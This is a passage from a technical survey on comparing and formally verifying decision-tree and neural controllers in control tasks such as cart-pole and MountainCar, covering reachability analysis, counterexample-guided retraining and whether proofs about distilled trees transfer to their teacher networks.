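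Starting at the root, the program either keeps the current test and updates the two branches separately, or regrows that whole part of the tree. With β = 1, replacing three nodes with three new ones is worthwhile only if it corrects more than three of the tree's errors on the training data. With a very large β, the program keeps the old tree unchanged, regardless of the new data.

The paper tests the method on six large classification data sets and recommends α = 5 and β = 1. With these settings, the updated trees were more similar to their predecessors than retrained trees were, and their accuracy was only a fraction of a percentage point lower. A reimplementation should follow the paper's text rather than its expanded formulas, which apply the penalty β to nodes that stay the same.

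The penalty measures changes to the text of the tree, which can be very different from changes in behaviour. Altering a test makes everything below it count as new, so lowering the root threshold of the velocity-first tree from 0.5 to 0.4 counts as changing all seven nodes. Relabelling its first leaf from "push right" to "push left" changes only one node, but reverses the action in every state with ω > 0.5. A path-pair check after the update would show the auditor how much each edit changes behaviour.

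### When one controller is a black box

A neural controller has no list of paths short enough to compare, so in practice the differences have to come from samples. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, describe a method called DeltaXplainer for two classifiers with yes-or-no outputs:

1. Pool the data used to train the two models.
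2. Run both models on each example and record whether they disagree.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts disagreement.
4. Keep the paths that end in "disagree", and merge the conditions on each feature into one range.

In a synthetic loan-approval task, this gave four rules covering 6.4 per cent of the examples. All four applied only to salaries above about 170,825. One condition was an age of at most 129.62, which is true of every real applicant, but the experiment had artificially raised the ages in part of the data.

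These rules are approximations of the disagreement, and their quality depends on its shape. Rida and colleagues trained one model on part of a data set about electricity prices, and a second model on that part plus another that they had altered. In the table, precision is the share of examples covered by the rules on which the models really disagree, and recall is the share of all disagreements that the rules cover:

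| Alteration | Smallest leaf allowed | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fixed shift | one example | 45 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Large fixed shift | 2.5% of examples | 3.4 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Small random noise | one example | 61.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Small random noise | 1% of examples | 2 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled values | one example | 550 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Shuffled values | 1% of examples | 30 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

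Three or four rules described a large, concentrated change well, but the method missed most of the small, scattered differences caused by noise. When each leaf had to hold at least 10 per cent of the examples, it found no rules for these differences. An auditor could easily mistake that empty list for evidence that the models agree.

Sampling can also miss a disagreement. If the cart-pole disagreement covers 1.25 per cent of states, 100 independent random states have a 28 per cent chance of containing none of it.

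When comparing controllers, the choice of states to sample matters as much as the number. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes running one controller and recording, at every step, the action the other would have taken. The two then swap roles, because each may reach states that the other never does. At each disagreement, the program also runs the other controller from that state for a few steps to show where its choice leads. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same kind of data to compare two controllers' preferences.

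Two controllers can choose different actions and still end up in the same state. For example, if one walks into a wall on its left and the other into a wall ahead, neither moves. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) therefore counts a state only if the different actions lead to different next states. It also ignores states that neither controller can reach. This shortens the list of differences, but an unreachable state may become reachable if the task changes.

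### Four meanings of "the same"

People who say that two controllers are the same may mean any of four things:

| Comparison | Question it answers | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | Which rules does an auditor have to read again? | Compare the trees node by node |
| Same function | Could the two ever choose different actions? | Check the pairs of paths |
| Same actions on visited states | Will they behave differently in this task, from these starting states? | Compare the closed loops, exactly or by sampling |
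| Same return | Does one perform better on average? | Run episodes, or calculate the returns from a model |

Each kind of sameness implies the ones below it, as long as both controllers run in the same system and receive the same features. The features can differ when a neural encoder supplies them, because retraining the encoder changes the controller without changing the tree.

None of the implications works in reverse, so the four checks can give four different results for the same edit. Lowering 0.5 to 0.4 at the root of the velocity-first tree changes every node by Simmons and colleagues' count, but it changes the controller's output only in one narrow region. If the pole never enters that region during testing, the edit changes none of the actions taken. If it does, the new push may still not affect the return, which is why some of the methods described earlier weight each disagreement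 by how much it reduces the return.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) show how much two of these verdicts can differ. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal controller for a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. For each network, a model checker computed every state the taxi could reach and the probability of every transition. The results were identical for 82 of the networks, all of which were certain to complete the five jobs.

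These networks still differed in how sensitive their outputs were to each feature. For example, some ranked fuel second and others ranked the taxi's horizontal position second. When Gross and colleagues asked for more jobs, five networks from this group no longer behaved alike. The table gives the probability that each completes all the jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
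| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

The optimal controller completes even ten jobs with certainty. Gross and colleagues attribute the divergence to the networks' internal differences, but they don't show that the feature rankings predict which network fails first. The table does show that the five networks were never the same function. They gave the same output in every state that the five-job task could reach, but the longer task took the taxi into states where their outputs differed.

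## What the rules imply once the controller runs

Whether a controller is safe and whether two controllers behave alike both depend on which states they reach. The rules fix the action in each state, but the next state also depends on how the cart and pole move. To find out whether the pole can fall, an engineer therefore also needs a model of the system, which is a function f that gives the next state for any state and action.

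*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) distinguishes open-loop verification, which covers only the controller's inputs and outputs, from closed-loop verification, which covers the states that result when the controller runs. An open-loop check might show that a car brakes whenever an obstacle is within ten metres. The car can pass this check and still crash if it reaches the ten-metre mark too fast to stop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that checks of single steps can't cover such long-term effects. The same gap exists for behaviour trees that contain a neural network. *BehaVerify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking behaviour trees, describes a closed-loop requirement that the tool could verify only for a network with perfect accuracy.

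### Staying safe and reaching a goal

Most closed-loop checks concern one of two requirements over a fixed number of steps *n*, called the horizon:

- invariance: from every allowed start, the state is in the safe set at every step up to *n*
- bounded reachability: from every allowed start, the state is in the goal set at some step up to *n*

Keeping the pole up is an invariance requirement, and getting the car out of the valley in MountainCar is a reachability requirement. With continuous states there are infinitely many starts, so no program can try them all one by one. Instead, the program works with whole sets of states. If Sᵢ contains every state the system can be in after *i* steps, and π(s) is the tree's action in state s, then

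Sᵢ₊₁ = { f(s, π(s)) : s in Sᵢ }

S₀ is the set of allowed starts, and the sets that follow are the reachable sets.

### One step of the check

Suppose a cart's position *x* increases by its velocity *v* at every step, and each push is added to the velocity. The tree has one test:

- if x > 0, push −0.1
- otherwise, push +0.1

The cart can start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, with a velocity between 0 and 0.2, so the possible starts fill a rectangle. One step of the check works like this:

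1. Cut the rectangle along the tree's tests, so that each piece belongs to one leaf.
2. Apply the leaf's action to each piece, and enclose the resulting states in a box given by the lowest and highest value of each feature.
3. Compare the boxes with the safe set, and stop if any part of a box lies outside it.
4. Otherwise, start again with the new boxes.

| Piece | Push | New position | New velocity |
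|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0 | −0.1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| x ≤ 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

If the cart has to stay between −1 and 1, both boxes are safe. The second box spans x = 0, so the next step cuts it in two, making three boxes in all.

Axis-aligned tests suit this method because they split a box into two smaller boxes, whereas an oblique test would leave pieces with slanted sides.

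### Proofs and false alarms

The boxes contain every state the cart can reach, but also some it can't. To reach position 0.5 in one step, the cart must start at 0.3 with a velocity of 0.2, which the push then reduces to 0.1. The first box also contains the state with position 0.5 and velocity −0.1, but no starting state leads to it.

If all the boxes stay inside the safe set, so does every state the system can reach. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) rounds the limits of every box outwards so that rounding errors can't invalidate the proof.

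An "unsafe" verdict is weaker, because the part of a box outside the safe set may contain only unreachable states. Suppose the tree had another leaf, for x > 0.4 AND v ≤ 0, whose action drove the cart into a wall. The first box overlaps this leaf, so the program would report a crash, even though no cart from these starts can be in that leaf after one step.

König and colleagues can also use zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with straight edges, such as slanted parallelograms. A zonotope can represent that a high position goes with a high velocity, so applying an action to it is exact if the new state is a weighted sum of the old features plus a constant. But cutting a zonotope along a threshold rarely leaves another zonotope, so the cuts now require approximation.

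### Why the pieces multiply

Each step can cut a box into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, so ℓ leaves and *k* steps can produce ℓᵏ pieces, or about 10⁶⁰ for two leaves and 200 steps. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues proved that the problem itself is hard. Even if each action moves the state at a constant speed, deciding whether a tree reaches its goal without entering a forbidden region is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. Theorists believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Without a step limit, no algorithm can decide every case.

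The number of pieces is usually much smaller than this worst case. A box needs no cutting if it lies within one leaf or if all the leaves it overlaps give the same action. König and colleagues also discard any box that lies inside another box with the same action, which loses nothing. Schilling and colleagues found that tree size mattered less than how often the reachable states straddled a threshold. But cart-pole controllers switch direction often, so their boxes keep crossing thresholds.

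### High returns and rare failures

König and colleagues' experiments, published in November 2026, began with six cart-pole trees that had average returns of at least 490 out of 500. VIPER produced three, and SYMPOL, which trains trees directly, produced the other three. The experiments tested whether the program could prove that each tree keeps the pole up and the cart on the track for 200 steps from every starting state the task allows.

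It could not verify any of the six for the full 200 steps, and verified one for only 27. Some checks ended because the program ran out of memory, and others may have been false alarms. However, König and colleagues found actual episodes in which two of the VIPER trees failed before step 200. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a failure.

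The return in cart-pole measures exactly the property the proof is about, so the reward is not the problem. But the return is averaged over starts, and 12 failures in 100 million are too few to change the average noticeably.

The six trees were typical of the 21 VIPER trees that König and colleagues checked, which had limits of between 2 and 128 leaves. They could not verify that any of the 21 was safe for 200 steps, and they found real failures in 20, so having only a few rules did not make a tree safe.

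### Retraining on counterexamples

When a check fails, VESPA uses the failure to retrain the tree. The program traces each unsafe box back through the actions that led to it, because starting a training episode with the pole already falling would be useless. It goes back 10 steps on cart-pole and all 200 on MountainCar. Half of the new training episodes start in the regions it finds, and the rest start as usual. The program then checks the retrained tree and keeps it if the proof covers at least as many steps as before on cart-pole, or more of the starting positions on MountainCar.

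For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only ordinary starts. All the trees came from SYMPOL and had a depth of 7. On MountainCar, the program divided the starting positions into 16,384 intervals and tried to prove for each that the car always reaches the goal within 200 steps.

| Measure | Before | With counterexamples | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, mean steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
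| Cart-pole, mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar, intervals proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar, runs with a complete proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On MountainCar, the loop usually ended with a complete proof and a better return. Most of the improvement came from retraining and rechecking, since ordinary starts did nearly as well.

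On cart-pole, two rounds of retraining with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them. No tree reached the full 200 steps, mainly because the program ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples. The trees in these runs may therefore be safe for longer than the step counts show.

The return on cart-pole fell by 73 points. König and colleagues suggest this happened because the retraining episodes stopped at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because the trees retrained from ordinary starts had the same limit and lost only 19 points. The median final return with counterexamples was still 492, so a minority of bad runs caused most of the loss.

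The paper also concludes that the counterexamples are real failures, but the evidence for this is much stronger for MountainCar than for cart-pole. In a separate test on MountainCar with fewer, wider intervals, 98.6 per cent of the intervals without a proof contained a run that actually missed the goal. On cart-pole, König and colleagues divided the set of starts that led to the first reported failure into 16 parts and checked each separately. In 16 of 21 cases, every part passed the step at which the full set had failed, so the failure reported at that step was a false alarm. The counterexamples were still useful for training, perhaps because a box that comes close to the limit also marks a risky region.

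Retraining can change a controller's actions anywhere and so create new failures. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes actions only in selected regions. The controllers it repairs divide the states into boxes with one action each, as a tree with constant leaves does. When a check fails, the method looks for another action that would keep the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step at a time, looking for an earlier action that allows a safe continuation. For example, if a car is already going too fast to stop when the danger appears, the repair has to change an earlier action. The method repaired controllers on three simulated tasks. When it finds no repair, it returns "unknown", since the controller may be safe even though the program can't prove it.

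### From ten steps to unlimited time

The first such proof for a VIPER tree covered only ten steps of cart-pole. Bastani and colleagues wrote the tree, the physics and the requirement as a single logical formula, with a separate copy of the state for each step. The solver Z3 then searched for a run in which the pole leans too far, and proved in 1.5 seconds that there was none. The tree had a single test, and the formula used a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. A ten-step check can also miss later failures. All six of the high-return trees pass König and colleagues' check for ten steps, including the two that are known to fail later.

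A proof over a limited time can be extended to unlimited time if the system always returns to the region where it started. Bastani and colleagues used this for a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle guards the fourth side. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the new position, so the paddle never misses.

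Their tree for this game had 31 nodes and scored perfectly in 50 test games. But Z3 found a start near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball. Bastani and colleagues fixed this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses.

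Schilling and colleagues check when the reachable set stops growing. If every state at the start of a new step already lies inside the boxes from earlier steps, later steps can't add anything new. They used this to prove that a five-node cart-pole tree keeps the pole close to upright forever. The failures that König and colleagues found involved different trees and different models of the physics, so the two results don't conflict. An attempt to verify a harder version, in which the pole starts hanging down, failed.

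Schilling and colleagues also enclose all the states between the controller's actions, which the other checks leave out. A controller acts at regular intervals, and a check that looks at the state only at those moments can miss a violation in between. A drone might be 0.98 metres from the middle of its corridor at one moment and 0.97 metres at the next, but 1.01 metres halfway between them. Their program proved within seven minutes that a drone controlled by a tree with 177 nodes stays inside its corridor and reaches the end. An earlier check of the neural controller that the tree imitated had to split the starting states into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes.

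### Ensembles and teams

A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of several trees and takes the action with the highest total, so no single path determines the action. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) checks ensembles by grouping states instead of propagating boxes.

The method starts with a few yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "the robot is within a metre of the wall" and "the robot is facing the wall". These two statements divide the states into four groups. The method draws an arrow from one group to another if the controller can take the robot from at least one state in the first group to a state in the second. If no chain of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the controller is safe however long it runs.

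Such a chain may again be a false alarm. One arrow may lead to one state in a group while the next arrow starts from a different state in the same group, so no single run follows both. In that case, the program adds statements that separate the two states and tries again.

Jain and colleagues found that ensembles were usually much faster to check than the networks they imitated. For some ensembles the proof took seconds, while checking the network was still unfinished after 12 hours. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extended the approach to systems with random outcomes in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, though their controllers are neural networks.

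Farooq and Iqbal used the model checker PRISM on the trees they had distilled for teams of drones, with about 1,800 leaves per drone. The drones moved on a 20 by 20 grid, so there were finitely many states. A team of five met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five that concerned safety. The calculated probability of a collision within 200 steps was 0.3 per cent, against a limit of 1 per cent. The team failed the other two requirements because it found all its targets too rarely and its drones did not specialise enough.

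A model of the whole team would have been too large, so Farooq and Iqbal modelled two drones at a time and added up the collision probabilities of all ten pairs. This sum can't be too low if the probability for each pair is correct. However, those probabilities depend on how the other drones behave, which Farooq and Iqbal estimated from 1,000 recorded runs, so the result is an estimate, not a proof. For a team of seven, they put the worst accumulated error at 1.68 percentage points. They state that the total would still be well below the 1 per cent limit with this error included, which is impossible because the error alone exceeds the limit.

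### Does a proof about the student cover the teacher?

If the network stays in use, a proof about the tree has to carry over from student to teacher, and there is a simple bound on how badly this can go wrong. Both controllers produce the same run until the first step at which they disagree. If they disagree with probability ε at each step, the chance of any disagreement in H steps is at most H × ε, so

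teacher's failure probability ≤ student's failure probability + H × ε

The drone trees disagreed with their networks in 2.1 per cent of decisions. Over 200 steps, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021, or about 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, a bound this large guarantees nothing. The bound would stay below the 1 per cent limit only if the tree and network disagreed in fewer than about one decision in 29,000.

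Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes. The networks collided in 0.2 per cent of episodes, close to the trees' 0.3 per cent, but found all their targets in 48.2 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for the trees. The simulations are good evidence about collisions from ordinary starts, but simulations of the same kind missed the rare cart-pole failures.

A student controller and the teacher it imitates can also get opposite safety verdicts. Jain and colleagues trained ensembles to imitate a network that steered a small robot and was known to drive it into walls. The ensembles were safe because they turned at the last step instead of moving forward. They call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. A proof that the ensembles were safe would have wrongly suggested that the network was safe too.

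In the simplified Pong game, by contrast, the tree had a losing run that the network did not. Bastani and colleagues point out that the network might have other losing runs that they had no way of finding.

### Cycles that never end

A controller can also fail by never settling down, as the chattering cart does. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for such behaviour in controllers that swing a pendulum up and hold it there. They compared deep networks, small networks and short formulas. One formula, from an earlier paper, sets the motor's torque to

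−7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27

where θ is the angle from upright and ω is the angular velocity. They tested it in two simulators that approximate the same motion with the same time step. The simulator used in training updates the velocity first and uses the new value to update the position, while the other uses the old velocity. The table gives mean returns, where 0 is the highest possible:

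| Controller | Training simulator | Other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Network with 10 neurons | −157 | −304 |
| Formula from the earlier paper | −150 | −703 |

The formula matched the deep network in the first simulator but did far worse in the second. From some starting states in the second simulator, the pendulum keeps swinging in a cycle and never settles upright. To rule out rounding error as the cause, Cyranka and colleagues wrote the cycle as a set of equations in which each state follows from the one before and the first follows from the last. They then used interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of possible rounding errors, to prove that these equations have an exact solution close to the simulated cycle.

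Some of their own formulas failed even in the training simulator. One had a worst return of −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, which is −1,000π², the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down without moving. Every term of the formula contains sin θ or ω, which are both zero in that position, so the motor never starts. A reader could have found this fault in the formula, and a slight nudge should be enough to get the pendulum moving. The cycles are more serious because nearby states stay close to them, and the cycles are much harder to see in the formula.

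Deep networks had the same kind of problem, but less often and usually in a milder form. Cyranka and colleagues proved that one network, which swings up the pole on a cart, has a cycle in the training simulator, but the cycle is only a small wobble near the target. They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Their evidence comes from two tasks, however, and in one version of the second, the worst run they found for a small network was far worse than the worst they found for the formula.

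A proof like König and colleagues' applies only to one simulator with one time step, and in these results changing the simulator was enough to create a cycle.

Later work has mostly tried to rule out such behaviour in advance. One method requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every moment until the system reaches its target. Such a system can't cycle, because the quantity would have to return to an earlier value. Bastani and colleagues had already used a Lyapunov function in 2018. Their ordinary cart-pole tree and its network both had perfect returns, but neither settled at the target. They therefore trained another tree, with linear leaves, to imitate a controller designed to be stable. Using a close approximation of the physics, they proved that this tree settles at the target if every feature starts within 0.03 of it.

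*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains the controller and the Lyapunov function together for systems whose equations are unknown. The method first learns a model from recorded data, then uses a solver to check the result. Checking an arbitrary controller after it has been trained is much harder. According to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), deciding whether a closed loop settles is NP-hard in general, even if the controller's network has a single neuron.
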